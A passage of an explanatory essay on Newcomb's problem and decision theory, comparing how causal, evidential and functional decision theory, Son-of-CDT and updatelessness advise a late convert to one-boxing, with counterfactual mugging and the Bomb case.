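that is, when e exceeds about 0.044. At 5%, the two sides are $1,075 and $950, and she should one-box. Someone who gave up two-boxing only a year ago may still find the dominance argument attractive, and she could be 90% confident in it without changing this result.

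The threshold depends on how much evidence her choice provides. If doubts about her sincerity reduce the value of one-boxing from $22,500 to $13,500, she needs a credence of about 0.074. If her choice also reveals an earlier leaning and the total is $71,250, a credence of 0.014 is enough. If she already knows everything about herself that the predictor could have read, she should take both boxes under both theories, so she has no need to hedge.

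The wager itself is meant for altruists. Suppose the boxes hold doses of a cure, one in the transparent box and possibly ten in the other, and the predictor is 99% reliable. One-boxing is better by 8.8 lives according to EDT and worse by one according to CDT. An altruist with only 1% credence in EDT should still take both boxes. But many other people, now or in the future, may reason as she does and face similar choices, so her one-boxing is evidence that they will one-box too. This evidence raises the stakes on EDT but not on CDT. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that she should one-box if there are about 1,025 such people and her choice makes each of them 1% more likely to one-box.

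The forty-year-old could use this argument if she planned to give her winnings away and cared what others achieved with theirs. With 1% credence in EDT, she would need other people's choices to multiply her evidential stakes by about 4.6. If she wants the money for herself, their choices don't increase those stakes.

The main objection to this is that stakes under different theories may have no common measure. Tarsney discusses the same objection in the debate over moral uncertainty, where sceptics argue that nobody can say how much a reason under Kant's theory weighs against a reason under a utilitarian one. He answers that theories can be compared when they have enough principles in common. MacAskill and colleagues think EDT and CDT easily meet this standard, because both can assign the same values to outcomes and differ only in the probabilities they use.

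Correlation with another person can make the stakes smaller on EDT, as a case from MacAskill and colleagues shows. The case answers a possible objection that a common scale of this kind favours EDT, because such correlations will usually make its stakes larger. You are playing for charity, and an evil twin who always chooses as you do is playing for half your stakes. His winnings go to a cause that cancels out your donations. On CDT, two-boxing is better by $10,000 whatever the twin does. On EDT, one-boxing is better by $4,800, half of what its advantage would be without the twin.

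This doesn't fully answer a convinced causal decision theorist. She can agree that a dollar has the same value on both theories and still deny that the $22,500 is at stake. On her view, it only measures how good the news would be. If she is certain of this, her credence in EDT is zero and hedging makes no difference to her.

If she isn't certain, she also has to decide whether to hedge or to act on whichever theory she thinks most likely. MacAskill and colleagues admit that we can't rule out the second option, and that uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty threatens an infinite regress. They leave open whether people ought to hedge. Someone with 90% credence in CDT and 10% in EDT should take one box if she hedges, and both boxes if she acts on the more likely theory.

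## Check whether the predictor ran the same procedure

The hedge between CDT and EDT leaves out functional decision theory (FDT), which evaluates the output of a person's procedure instead of her act. To apply FDT, the forty-year-old has to find out whether the predictor ran or modelled the procedure she uses now. The date of the examination matters only because it affects whether the predictor could have done so.

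### The formal rule

Yudkowsky and Soares define the theory's recommendation roughly as follows:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest value of E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

- P is her probability distribution over how things are. It covers mathematical facts as well as physical ones, so it includes a probability for each output her own procedure might give.
- G is a graph of which variables depend on which.
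- x is everything she has observed.
- V is the value of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value on the supposition after the bar.
- do(… = a) is an instruction to set one variable to a, recalculate everything downstream of it in G, and leave the rest alone.
- "FDT(P, G, x)", in quotation marks, is the variable in her model that stands for her procedure's output. Without the quotation marks, it is the output itself, which she doesn't need to know in advance.

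In the same notation, under CDT she picks the act with the highest value of E(V | do(Act = a), x). Her observations update her probabilities under CDT, whereas under FDT they determine which variable she sets, because a procedure can give different outputs for different sets of observations.

The graph has to show correctly what depends on the output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from coincidence. The answers of two calculators working out the same sum are linked in this way. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, because the second would still be pink if someone had bought a green one instead of the first.

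### Applying it to each examination

With the snapshot predictor from the earlier calculation and f at 1/40, setting her procedure's output to one-boxing instead of two-boxing raises the probability of a full box from 0.00125 to 0.02375. Her expected gain from one-boxing is $21,500, after subtracting the $1,000 she gives up.

EDT could give the same figure, unless she was already certain that she had been sincere over the past year. Under FDT, her certainty makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why with Fiona, an imaginary agent who follows FDT in the ordinary problem. She knows she one-boxes, so she is 99% sure the million is there. She still leaves the thousand, because when she considers taking it, she supposes that her procedure had recommended taking it, and in that case the predictor would probably have left the box empty.

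If the forty-year-old learns that the snapshot dates from when she was twenty-two, then under FDT she should take both boxes. The predictor examined a procedure she has since given up, so its forecast doesn't depend on the output of the procedure she uses now.

With a forward predictor, the advice depends on how it foresaw her choice. It may have simulated her life up to the moment she faces the boxes, or foreseen which procedure she would adopt and then worked out what that procedure recommends. Either way, it modelled her present procedure eighteen years in advance. But it may have relied only on the fact that curious twenty-two-year-olds tend to become one-boxers by forty. In that case its forecast matches her choice without depending on her procedure, much as the two calculators match in colour.

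| What the predictor did | Does the forecast depend on her present procedure? | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Read her procedure last spring | Yes | One box |
| Read her procedure at twenty-two | No | Both boxes |
| At twenty-two, simulated her up to the choice | Yes | One box |
| At twenty-two, foresaw her new procedure and worked out its recommendation | Yes | One box |
| At twenty-two, used statistics about people like her | No | Both boxes |

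EDT can disagree with the last row if she doesn't know which traits the predictor measured.

### How far back the procedure reaches

Soares argues that this kind of influence extends only to what comes after the procedure is first instantiated. A procedure is instantiated wherever something runs it or reasons accurately about its output, and some of those instances may lie in your past.

If the forty-year-old's procedure has only ever run in her own head, the first place is a year ago, and a reading from when she was twenty-two is out of reach. If a forward predictor worked out at that time what the procedure would recommend, the first place was in the predictor's own reasoning. It made its forecast and filled the box afterwards, so both are within reach. (Other people may have used the same procedure before she was born, but that doesn't help her unless the forecast depended on what they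 were running.)

Soares also distinguishes a person from the procedure they follow. He imagines a weaker predictor, Omicron, who can easily tell whether you will one-box but can't work out what you would draw on a whiteboard, because that would take a model of your whole mind. Predicting the box choice takes only a model of the rule you choose by, so Omicron runs your procedure without running your whole mind. Soares concludes that he himself does not control the past, although his procedure does. In his analogy, someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the answer. Later, you check whether 1331 is prime. One step of your calculation is the same division, but it would be odd to say that your longer calculation caused the bet.

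He was replying to Joe Carlsmith, who had argued for a more personal kind of control. In *Can you control the past?* (2021), Carlsmith imagines that you are a deterministic AI system with a perfect copy far away, and that you both receive identical inputs. Whatever you write on your whiteboard also appears on the copy's. Carlsmith thinks you control what the copy writes, even though no signal could reach it in time.

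Carlsmith told Soares that the idea would probably keep feeling magical to him, because he identifies with his whole self. If his procedure were also running in a squid-like person ten light-years away, he would feel that he was controlling something distant and separate from him. Soares answered with a game in which two people do best by hunting a stag together, though either can safely catch a hare alone. Both players reach the same conclusion through the same simple reasoning, which controls both their choices without either player controlling the other. If they had to draw matching pictures instead, they would fail. Carlsmith found this way of talking coherent but was not strongly attached to it or to his own.

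He also asked whether people control the output of their own procedures. Soares replied that his procedure controls him, but he made an exception for people who are still torn between decision theories. Their choices depend in a messy way on their personality and on arguments they have just heard, so the procedure is barely distinct from the whole person. The forty-year-old was like this while she was changing her mind. A predictor as limited as Omicron might not have been able to forecast her choice then, though it probably could now.

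### Whether she was already running it at twenty-two

At twenty-two she would have taken both boxes. But she was already disposed to give up two-boxing once she heard certain arguments, so one could say she was running her present procedure all along.

The formal rule gives this view some support, because a procedure takes observations as its input and the arguments she has heard are among her observations. On this reading, her procedure stayed the same when she was thirty-nine and only its input x changed. Similarly, a chess player who plays differently after reading a book on openings may still choose her moves in the same way.

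Carlsmith offers a second argument. Suppose someone copies you on Monday and you choose on Friday. If you are deterministic, what the copy will do when it receives Friday's inputs is already determined on Monday. Whichever button you press on Friday, the copy was already going to press the same one. Likewise, if her life is deterministic, her state at twenty-two and everything that has happened to her since lead to today's choice, and by choosing she settles what they were always going to lead to.

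The case against is that she chose by dominance at twenty-two. Her openness to argument was a character trait that might have led her to a different theory if she had read different books. If openness were enough to count as running a procedure, most people would be running several incompatible ones at once. One reply to Soares makes a related point about Omicron. If Omicron knows what each decision theory recommends but can't tell which one you will settle on, its forecast doesn't depend on the theory you settle on, so you have no incentive to become someone who one-boxes against it.

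A strict "no" has a drawback, however. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay describes Alice and Bob, who reason causally until a talk leads them to a new decision theory. Afterwards they one-box if the predictor examined them after the talk, but take both boxes if it examined them before, even when they are told that it could foresee how the talk would end. The commenter doubts that this is sane. If the predictor really did foresee their conversion, the date of the talk seems to be the wrong basis for their choice.

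On a third view, what matters is what the two parties know about each other, including what each knows that the other knows, so there is no need to find the boundary of anyone's procedure. They can treat this shared knowledge as a small common procedure and both act on it. If the predictor knew when she was twenty-two that she would follow a good argument wherever it led, and she knows today that it knew this and used it, that may be enough to link her choice to the forecast. But she doesn't know when the predictor examined her or how it works, so they share very little knowledge. On this view, she would do better to investigate the predictor than to analyse her younger self.

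With a snapshot predictor, she can leave the question open. Even if she was already running the same procedure at twenty-two, the predictor recorded its output for the observations she had then, and today she is setting its output for the observations she has now. These are separate variables in the formal rule. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks whether we may hold one such output fixed while supposing a change in another. If we may not, he warns, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. She remembers what she would have done at twenty-two, so it is natural for her to hold that output fixed. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects a whole policy, covering every possible set of observations. That version raises the question of updateless choice.)

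With other predictors, she can ask whether the forecast would have been different if the arguments she met at thirty-nine had left her a two-boxer. If so, the forecast depended on how she responds to those arguments, whatever we call the procedure she was running when the predictor examined her. A forecast from a full simulation would have been different, but one from a snapshot would not, and a guess based only on her open-mindedness probably would not either.

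### Criticisms of the theory

All of this assumes that there are facts about what depends on a procedure's output, which many academic philosophers doubt. Schwarz, who refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal, points out that a procedure is a mathematical function, so supposing that it gave a different output is supposing something impossible, like a largest prime number. When mathematicians do this, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, some of which must be false, and that people are fairly good at working out how others' predictions respond to them. That shows that people have useful habits of thought here, but it doesn't provide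 a theory of what would follow if a procedure's output were different.

Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem", which is at least possible. It would suit a recent convert well, because the formal rule assumes that she follows FDT, but after a year she may follow it only when the stakes are low. She can still ask what kind of agent she is and what the predictor would have concluded about such an agent.

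The blogger Bentham's Bulldog took the criticism further in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). A predictor hardly ever runs exactly your algorithm, so to apply FDT you need to know whether a similar algorithm's output would also have been different if yours had been. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this question has no answer, in which case FDT gives no advice even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. An obvious repair is to ask how likely the predictor's output is, given yours. But your output may also be evidence about your genes, so the repaired theory would advise people not to smoke in the lesion case, which is the mistake FDT was meant to avoid.

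A decision theorist replied with a "pragmatic" version called p-FDT, which works in four steps:

1. Work out what CDT recommends and what it is worth.
2. Look for processes in the world that probably match your own decision process, in the sense that you can translate the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other.
3. For each match, find the best choice on the assumption that the other process will choose correspondingly, and weight the result by the probability that the match is real.
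4. Follow the best of these choices if it beats CDT's recommendation, and otherwise follow CDT.

You can check whether a predictor ran your procedure by comparing code, testing both processes on many inputs, or checking the predictor's record with randomised trials. A gene correlated with two-boxing fails these checks because nobody can show that the gene would have been different if you had chosen differently. So p-FDT recommends smoking in the lesion case, and two-boxing against a predictor that reads the gene.

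The forty-year-old could use this method without deciding exactly where one procedure ends and another begins. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that a forecast made at twenty-two matches her present procedure, one-boxing gains her about $10,000 in expectation and costs her $1,000. But Bentham's Bulldog could answer that the third step still assumes that another process would change along with hers, and that if there is no fact about whether it would, she has nothing to assign the 1% probability to. The method seems strongest when the predictor runs a recent and detailed copy of her, because she could test whether the copy's choices match hers. It helps least with her younger self, whom nobody can now test.

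Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that there is a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm, and quotes an example from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign where ours shows a minus. The two machines compute the same thing in different notation if the foreign minus sign means "positive", but different things if it means "negative". MacAskill adds that if part of the US economy had the same structure as your algorithm, FDT would require you to consider how your choice changes the economy. The defender of p-FDT answers that the calculators match once you translate the signs, whatever their makers meant by them, and that nobody has found a usable match between a brain and the economy.

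MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice must switch abruptly as predictors become more sophisticated. The reply accepts this and explains why. Suppose Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and a predictor goes by nationality. Your choice doesn't affect your nationality, so you should take both boxes. You should usually do the same against a shrewd human judge of character, whose intuition tracks your reasoning only loosely. Against a full simulation of you, one-boxing is better. By this standard, a predictor that knew only that she was an open-minded student at twenty-two is much like the one that goes by nationality.

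Other objections concern advice that seems absurd. In one of Schwarz's cases, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never face blackmail again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it. Bentham's Bulldog uses MacAskill's case of a predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times. It has left a note saying that it put a bomb in the left-hand box because it expected you to take the right-hand one, which costs $100. Under FDT, you should take the left-hand box and burn to death. The defender of p-FDT compares the predictor to an extortionist who attacks only companies it expects to pay. A company that never pays will almost always escape attack, and it accepts the rare disaster as a consequence of its policy. He doesn't think the word "rational"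 settles whether we should judge the policy or the act.

Both cases depend on knowing what the predictor did, and the forty-year-old's box is opaque. Another case, from Schwarz, is closer to hers because it concerns a decision somebody made long ago. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So FDT tells him to have children. A commenter objected that the case is inconsistent, because each father must have had a father who reasoned in the same way. Schwarz answered that it need only be likely that the father reasoned like the son. He grants that purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime with FDT, but he thinks it is better to judge a decision theory by how well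 it does in each problem, however the problem arose.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse between deeply held intuitions and proposes reading theories like FDT as accounts of commitment. On that reading, the forty-year-old would need to know when she committed herself and whether the predictor could take her commitment into account, which again depends on the kind of predictor.

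### Whether she is the predictor's simulation

Neal's exception for predictors that simulate the participant may give even a causal decision theorist a reason to one-box here. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson notes that you could base your choice on anything. His example is a player who thinks of a summer camp, a counsellor and a hidden candy bar, counts 27 letters in their names, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, a predictor would have to know everything about the player. Aaronson concludes that the predictor must run a simulation so detailed that the simulation is a copy of you. If you are that copy, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

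The forty-year-old can estimate the probability that she is simulated. Suppose the predictor ran one exact simulation of her current choice with probability 0.025, and otherwise ran none. On average, 1,000 such cases contain 1,000 real women and 25 simulated ones. If she counts all 1,025 equally, an approach philosophers call the self-indication assumption, her probability of being simulated is 25/1,025, or about 0.0244. Under the self-sampling assumption, she instead divides her credence equally within each possible world. She is then equally likely to be the real or the simulated woman in worlds with a simulation, so her probability of being simulated is half of 0.025, or 0.0125.

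Let s be her chance of being simulated. One-boxing causes a gain of M if she is simulated and a loss of K if she is real, so on CDT she should one-box when

sM > (1 − s)K.

With the usual payoffs, one-boxing is better if s exceeds about 0.001, and both estimates are well above that. One-boxing is better by about $23,400 if she counts all runs equally and by about $11,500 if she divides her credence within each world. If the probability of a simulation equals the fraction of her forty years that has passed since she adopted the procedure, one-boxing becomes better once she has held it for about 15 days on the first approach and 29 days on the second.

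These figures are illustrations, and they depend above all on the assumption that a simulated woman cares about the real woman's money. Aaronson makes this assumption explicitly in the comments under his post. Without it, a simulated woman has no reason to one-box, since the real woman gets the million. If she values a dollar for the real woman at a tenth of a dollar for herself, one-boxing is still better on both estimates, but at a hundredth, she should take both boxes.

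Carlsmith doubts that uncertainty about who you are can rescue CDT, and his twin case suggests why. You and your copy can each send the other a million dollars or take a thousand, and you don't care what happens to copies. Even if you have no idea which of the two you are, sending the million causes the other one to get it, while taking the thousand makes you richer. So under CDT you both take the thousand, although you would each have received a million if you had both sent it.

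It must also be possible, given what she remembers, that she is the simulation. If the predictor copied her last spring and ran the copy at once, the copy has no memories of the summer. She remembers the summer, so she knows that she is not that copy, unless the predictor invented a summer for it. In reply to a comment by Robin Hanson, Aaronson says that the problem is strange because the predictor is supposed to gather its last data at the very moment of choice. A snapshot predictor gathers its data months or years earlier, so f is a poor estimate of the chance that she is simulated. With a forward predictor, the argument may apply even if it examined her at twenty-two, provided it simulated her whole life up to the boxes. If she were sure that it had done so once, her chance of being the simulation would be one half on either approach.

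A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that the predictor needs to forecast only the box choice, which may involve only a small part of the brain. Soares's Omicron is a predictor of that sort. The commenter added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a player knew and accepted it. Aaronson answered that a player could still let the choice depend on some childhood memory. But the forty-year-old has adopted a settled procedure, and her choice doesn't depend on such a memory. A predictor could probably forecast it without creating anyone who has her experiences. FDT could still give her a reason to one-box against such a predictor, because the predictor would have modelled her procedure, but CDT would not, because she could be sure that she was the real woman.

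## Decide what to do if you adopted the procedure after the prediction

Suppose the forty-year-old learns that the predictor last examined her two years ago, a year before she adopted her procedure. If it took a snapshot of how she made decisions then, f is 0 and one-boxing loses her $1,000. The decision is harder if the predictor could foresee that she would change. Her reason for changing then matters too, because someone who adopts one-boxing for causal reasons should adopt a version that still two-boxes when the predictor examined her before the change.

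### The procedure a causal reasoner would write

Suppose a causal decision theorist expects to face Newcomb's problem and can rewrite her decision procedure at 7 p.m. She doesn't know whether the predictor has examined her yet, but she will know by the time she chooses which boxes to take. Let p be the chance that the box is full if the predictor has already examined her, and assume that a predictor who examines her later would read her new procedure correctly. The table gives her expected payoffs, calculated using CDT.

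| Procedure she writes at 7 p.m. | Examined before 7 p.m. | Examined after 7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | pM + K | K |
| Always take one box | pM | M |
| Take one box only if examined after 7 p.m. | pM + K | M |

Under CDT, p is the same in every row, because nothing she writes at 7 p.m. can affect an earlier examination. The third procedure is therefore at least as good as the others in both columns. If the examination is equally likely to have come before or after 7 p.m., the third procedure is worth $500 more than always taking one box.

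Decision theorists call the third procedure Son-of-CDT. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an agent that follows it acts as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its choices and causally downstream of its creation. If the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out what its successor would be like, the successor takes both boxes. Any agents the successor creates keep the date of the successor's creation as their cut-off.

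The forty-year-old adopted one-boxing a year ago, but the predictor finished examining her two years ago. If she adopted it only because being a one-boxer would pay her in future, she should take both boxes against this predictor.

Mitchell Porter's *Is causal decision theory plus self modification enough* suggested that a causal reasoner who can rewrite herself can deal with most problems of this kind. Critics replied that she will always make an exception for forecasts that are already complete, because she has no causal reason to give up money for their sake. One reader described a case very close to the forty-year-old's. A predictor fills the box according to whether an AI was a one-boxer a year ago, and the AI was a two-boxer then but has since rewritten itself. The reader worried that Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, would have the AI give up the thousand for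 nothing. The theory need not do so, because the contents of the box depend on the procedure the AI ran a year ago.

The philosopher Eric Barnes, quoted in the same discussion, concluded in 1997 that taking both boxes is the rational act, but that rational people will usually take one box because they have rationally adopted the disposition to do so. This leaves open whether the disposition it was rational to adopt covers predictions made before a person adopted it.

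### Is there a motive for the exception?

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that CDT, if it can modify itself, turns into "a crippled and inelegant form" of his own theory. It is crippled because of the exception. In a discussion of the idea, one commenter denied that a causal reasoner would have any motive to write the exception.

The commenter imagined a predictor that examines an agent's code at 6:59, a minute before the agent rewrites itself. If the predictor is as accurate as the problem specifies, it can already predict what the agent will do at 7:00. It fills the box for an agent about to become a plain one-boxer and leaves it empty for one about to write the exception. So the exception appears to cost the agent a million dollars. The commenter added that everyone who follows such a theory once followed something else. In principle, an agent that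 rewrote itself at 7:00 is no different from an adult who says she didn't understand the theory as a child.

By the reply's causal calculation, the rewrite has no effect on what is in the box because the predictor looked at 6:59, so the exception gains the agent $1,000. The agent can't object that the predictor knew how it would change its code, because an agent that gave weight to this would not be following CDT and would have one-boxed to begin with.

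The commenter eventually traced the disagreement to an ambiguity in how to extend CDT, which in its usual form does not cover self-modification. The commenter had assumed that the old procedure chooses a general replacement without dictating what the replacement does in particular problems, while the other side had assumed that the old procedure can dictate this.

The table shows how much CDT's recommendation depends on that assumption. If the agent can choose only between the first two procedures, CDT recommends always taking one box unless the chance that the examination is already over exceeds 99.9%. If the third procedure is also available, CDT recommends it instead. The reply seems right on this point, since an agent using CDT can consider a more detailed plan. In a similar argument elsewhere, a defender of plain one-boxing noticed that they had tacitly assumed creating a successor would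 make the predictor look again and fill the box. If the predictor does look again, even a causal reasoner has a good reason to change procedures, but the examination then no longer comes before the adoption.

People can't edit their own code, so they have a causal reason to leave out the exception. A habit of one-boxing with a clause about dates may be harder to keep, and harder for a later predictor to recognise. Suppose the examination is equally likely to have come before or after the rewrite. If the clause makes a later examination just 0.1 percentage points less likely to give the result "one-box", it loses as much as it gains on average. So a causal decision theorist might sensibly cultivate the habit without the clause. She would still say that the forty-year-old, on learning that the examination came first, should break the habit if possible.

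### Alice, Bob and the meeting agenda

The story of Alice and Bob, told in the replies to Carlsmith, began as a defence of causal reasoning. Both fully trust CDT throughout. They agree that you should take both boxes if the problem surprises you, but commit to one-boxing beforehand if you get the chance. Alice suggests that they commit now, just in case. Bob thinks the commitment should cover every problem of this type, and after a lot of mathematics they arrive at something very like FDT.

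Another commenter objected that they would really end up with Son-of-CDT, and thought its cut-off date unreasonable. Suppose two predictors are each 99% accurate about Alice's eventual choice. One examines her a minute before the talk and the other a minute after. With the cut-off, she receives an average of $11,000 from the first predictor and $990,000 from the second. If the talk had made her a plain one-boxer, she would have averaged $990,000 from each. The two forecasts are equally accurate and concern the same choice, so it seems arbitrary to treat them differently because the examinations were two minutes apart.

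The storyteller nearly conceded, then thought of a causal reply. Suppose the predictor saw only the meeting agenda, on which Alice had written how she planned to persuade Bob. The agenda stays the same whether or not they adopt the cut-off, so they gain nothing by giving up the thousand. The storyteller admitted that the reply works less well if the predictor scanned the source code of every living human.

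The agenda is also a poor test of the two theories, because Alice and Bob should take both boxes under FDT too. A forecast based on a sheet of paper would have been the same whatever procedure they settled on. The theories differ only when the predictor worked out how the conversation would go and which procedure would come out of it. The causal decision theorist then has to rely on dominance. She can fairly say that the date isn't arbitrary for her, because it separates what the rewrite can affect from what it can't. But someone who already thinks that a forecast she didn't cause can give her a reason will find the cut-off just as odd as before.

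The forty-year-old's choice should therefore depend on why she changed. If she still accepts the dominance argument and became a one-boxer to prepare for future predictors, then by her own reasoning she should take both boxes now. If she changed because she came to reject the dominance argument, she has no reason to treat predictions made before the change differently, so she should one-box against a predictor that foresaw her present reasoning.

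### Paying for a coin that has already fallen

Her box is opaque, so she can hope that the million is there. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov describes a case without that hope. A trustworthy predictor tells you that it tossed a fair coin and got tails. On heads, it would have given you $10,000, provided it expected you to pay $100 on tails. It now asks you for the $100. You had never heard of the game, so you had no chance to commit yourself, and you will never meet the predictor again.

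Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

Paying after the toss loses you $100, so under CDT you should refuse. EDT favors one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but here it also favors refusing, because you already know that the coin came up tails and paying gives you no further evidence about how it landed. Someone who pays is making an updateless choice, which means she follows the policy that looked best before she learned how the coin fell.

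One early reader defended paying by imagining the opposite result. The coin comes up heads, and the predictor tells you it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated you on tails and you refused to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, which requires actually paying when asked. Other readers answered that the even chance no longer exists once the coin has landed. The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version, where the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, then pays $10,000 if you would have paid on the other side. People who pay always finish $9,900 ahead, while those who ignore the side that didn't come up always finish with nothing.

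Another reader supposed that a second predictor might give $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay. If p is the chance of meeting this predictor instead of Nesov's, paying is the better policy only if $4,950 × (1 − p) exceeds $10,000 × p, so p must be below about 33%.

### How long a period the policy needs

The calculation for short adoption periods carries over to the coin, with one change. Suppose that on heads the predictor would have relied on a single snapshot of you, taken at a random moment of your life. Keep f as before, and let a and b be the chances that a snapshot from your adoption period correctly identifies a payer and a refuser. Being a payer then raises your chance of the $10,000, if the coin comes up heads, by f(a + b − 1). The policy is worth having in advance when

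½ × f(a + b − 1) × $10,000 > ½ × $100,

that is, when f(a + b − 1) exceeds 0.01.

If a and b are both 0.95, f has to exceed about 0.011, or about 162 days in a life of forty years. This threshold is the same as in Newcomb's problem with a prize a hundred times the sure gain. This illustration relies on the same assumptions as the earlier calculation. The forty-year-old's one year is more than twice as long as she needs. Before she knows how the coin fell, the policy is worth $62.50 to her, compared with $4,950 to someone whom the predictor is certain to read correctly.

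If she knows that the snapshot came before she adopted the policy, f is 0. The predictor would have based its prediction on her old self and given her nothing on heads, so paying loses $50 on average even from the point of view of someone who hasn't seen the coin. A fully updateless person should therefore also refuse.

The disagreement is therefore about predictors that would have foreseen that she would become updateless. Suppose the coin fell on Monday, she became updateless on Tuesday, and the predictor asks her for $100 on Wednesday. If the coin had come up heads, the predictor would have worked out on Monday what she would do on Wednesday if asked. If she didn't know on Tuesday how the coin had fallen, she still gave heads an even chance, and paying is the better policy by those beliefs. But if she already knew that it had come up tails, the best policy by her Tuesday beliefs is to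 refuse. In that case, to justify paying, she has to appeal to beliefs she held before she became updateless and explain why she should act on them now.

### Three answers for the late adopter

Under full updatelessness, she should go back. The ideal policy is the one that looks best from a starting point where both sides of the coin are still possible, and it makes no difference when she first accepted this. But she may have no suitable starting point. At twenty-two she had never considered predictors of this kind, so her beliefs at that age don't settle what she should do about one. Returning to those beliefs would also mean setting aside all the useful things she has learned since, which she would hardly want to do.

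Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose in *Open-minded updatelessness* that when a committed agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of, it should revise its prior (the probabilities it starts from, before it takes account of any evidence) and use the revised prior to judge the commitment again. In an example from *Open minded updatelessness*, the version posted for discussion, an agent realises only after committing herself that the predictor might be crazy. They think it is better for her to judge the commitment by the prior she should have had, given everything she is aware of now, than to go on judging it as her less aware self would.

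This helps the late adopter because she can use a prior that her younger self should have had but didn't. She has reason to revise that prior when she first hears about such predictors, but not when she learns that the coin came up tails, since tails was always possible. So on the open-minded view she should still pay if the predictor would have foreseen her choice.

The decision theorist Abram Demski defends a related view and doubts that she should keep paying forever. In his example, the predictor returns every week with the same coin and asks for another $100. Full updatelessness implies that if paying is right the first time, it is right every time. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for paying so much for the sake of a result that never happened.

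Demski considers the objection that anyone who updates on the coin has an incentive to rewrite herself so that she doesn't. He replies that this holds only if she trusts the prior she would be freezing. People are still working out which prior is right, so they should sometimes let experience correct it. As a rough illustration, he supposes that you have $500, that the predictor will come five times, and that the versions of you who see heads and tails bargain over how often you pay. If they settle on the number that maximises the product of their final wealth, you pay twice. He doesn't offer this as a finished theory, and he leaves open exactly when one should update.

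The third answer comes from reading FDT as an account of commitment, in which a person commits herself, as early as she can, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. When she is asked to pay, she pays out of loyalty to the self who made the commitment. Someone who became updateless only after learning that the coin came up tails has no such self to be loyal to. By the time she could have made the commitment, she knew that she would lose.

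A defender could argue that the general commitment has no date in it, so it might cover bargains from before she made it. But she would need a reason to extend it backwards, and the causal reason for making commitments isn't one. The proposal's author accepts that Son-of-CDT is a problem in principle, but thinks people can ignore it because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. That is reasonable for real life, but the cases considered here involve such a predictor.

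The late adopter also never bound herself in Schwarz's strict sense. Binding herself that way would have left her with nothing to decide. Since she still has a choice, she needs some other argument to justify paying.

The table shows whether she should pay the first $100 under each view. The last column covers the case where she adopted the policy before learning how the coin had fallen.

| | Snapshot from before she adopted the policy | Forecast from before, which foresaw her choice | Examination after she adopted the policy |
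|---|---|---|---|
| Son-of-CDT | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Full updatelessness | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Open-minded updatelessness | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Loyalty to an actual commitment | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

In the middle column, the late adopter has to choose between the views. The commitment reading seems the most convincing if she already knew she had lost when she adopted the policy. She can accept everything Nesov says about the policy's value before the toss and still ask why she should pay for a bargain she could have entered only after losing it. The open-minded view has the better case if she had not yet seen the result, because she adopted the policy while it still looked worthwhile to her.

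### When the cost is a life

Following a policy that you already know will lead to a loss is harder to defend when the loss is much larger than $100. MacAskill designed the Bomb case, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, to test the idea with such a loss. As described earlier, you can take the left-hand box and burn to death, or pay $100 to take the right-hand one. The predictor, now long dead, simulated you and predicted that you would take the right-hand box. You can see the bomb, and you are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation or any later predictor.

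Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take the bomb, because if your procedure recommended the left-hand box, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left that box empty. MacAskill objects that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that when you are certain of your situation and of the payoff of each act, you should choose the act with the highest payoff.

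The policy does look good in advance. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, so someone who always goes left saves $100 almost every time. Even if she values her life at $10 million, her expected loss from the risk of burning is far less than a cent. Defenders compare the person facing the bomb to a gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost. But a gambler who has lost has usually handed over the stake already, while the person facing the bomb can still keep hers.

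Some defenders point out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb, she was responding to a different situation, and you can pay the $100 without breaking any sensible policy. If she did see one, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A person who cares only about herself may then reason that nothing she does matters if she is simulated, but that she will burn if she is real and takes the left-hand box, so she should take the right-hand one. Before looking, she would have preferred to bind herself to the left-hand box. But as one participant in the discussion said, she did not bind herself, and it is hard to show that she is now irrational to save her life.

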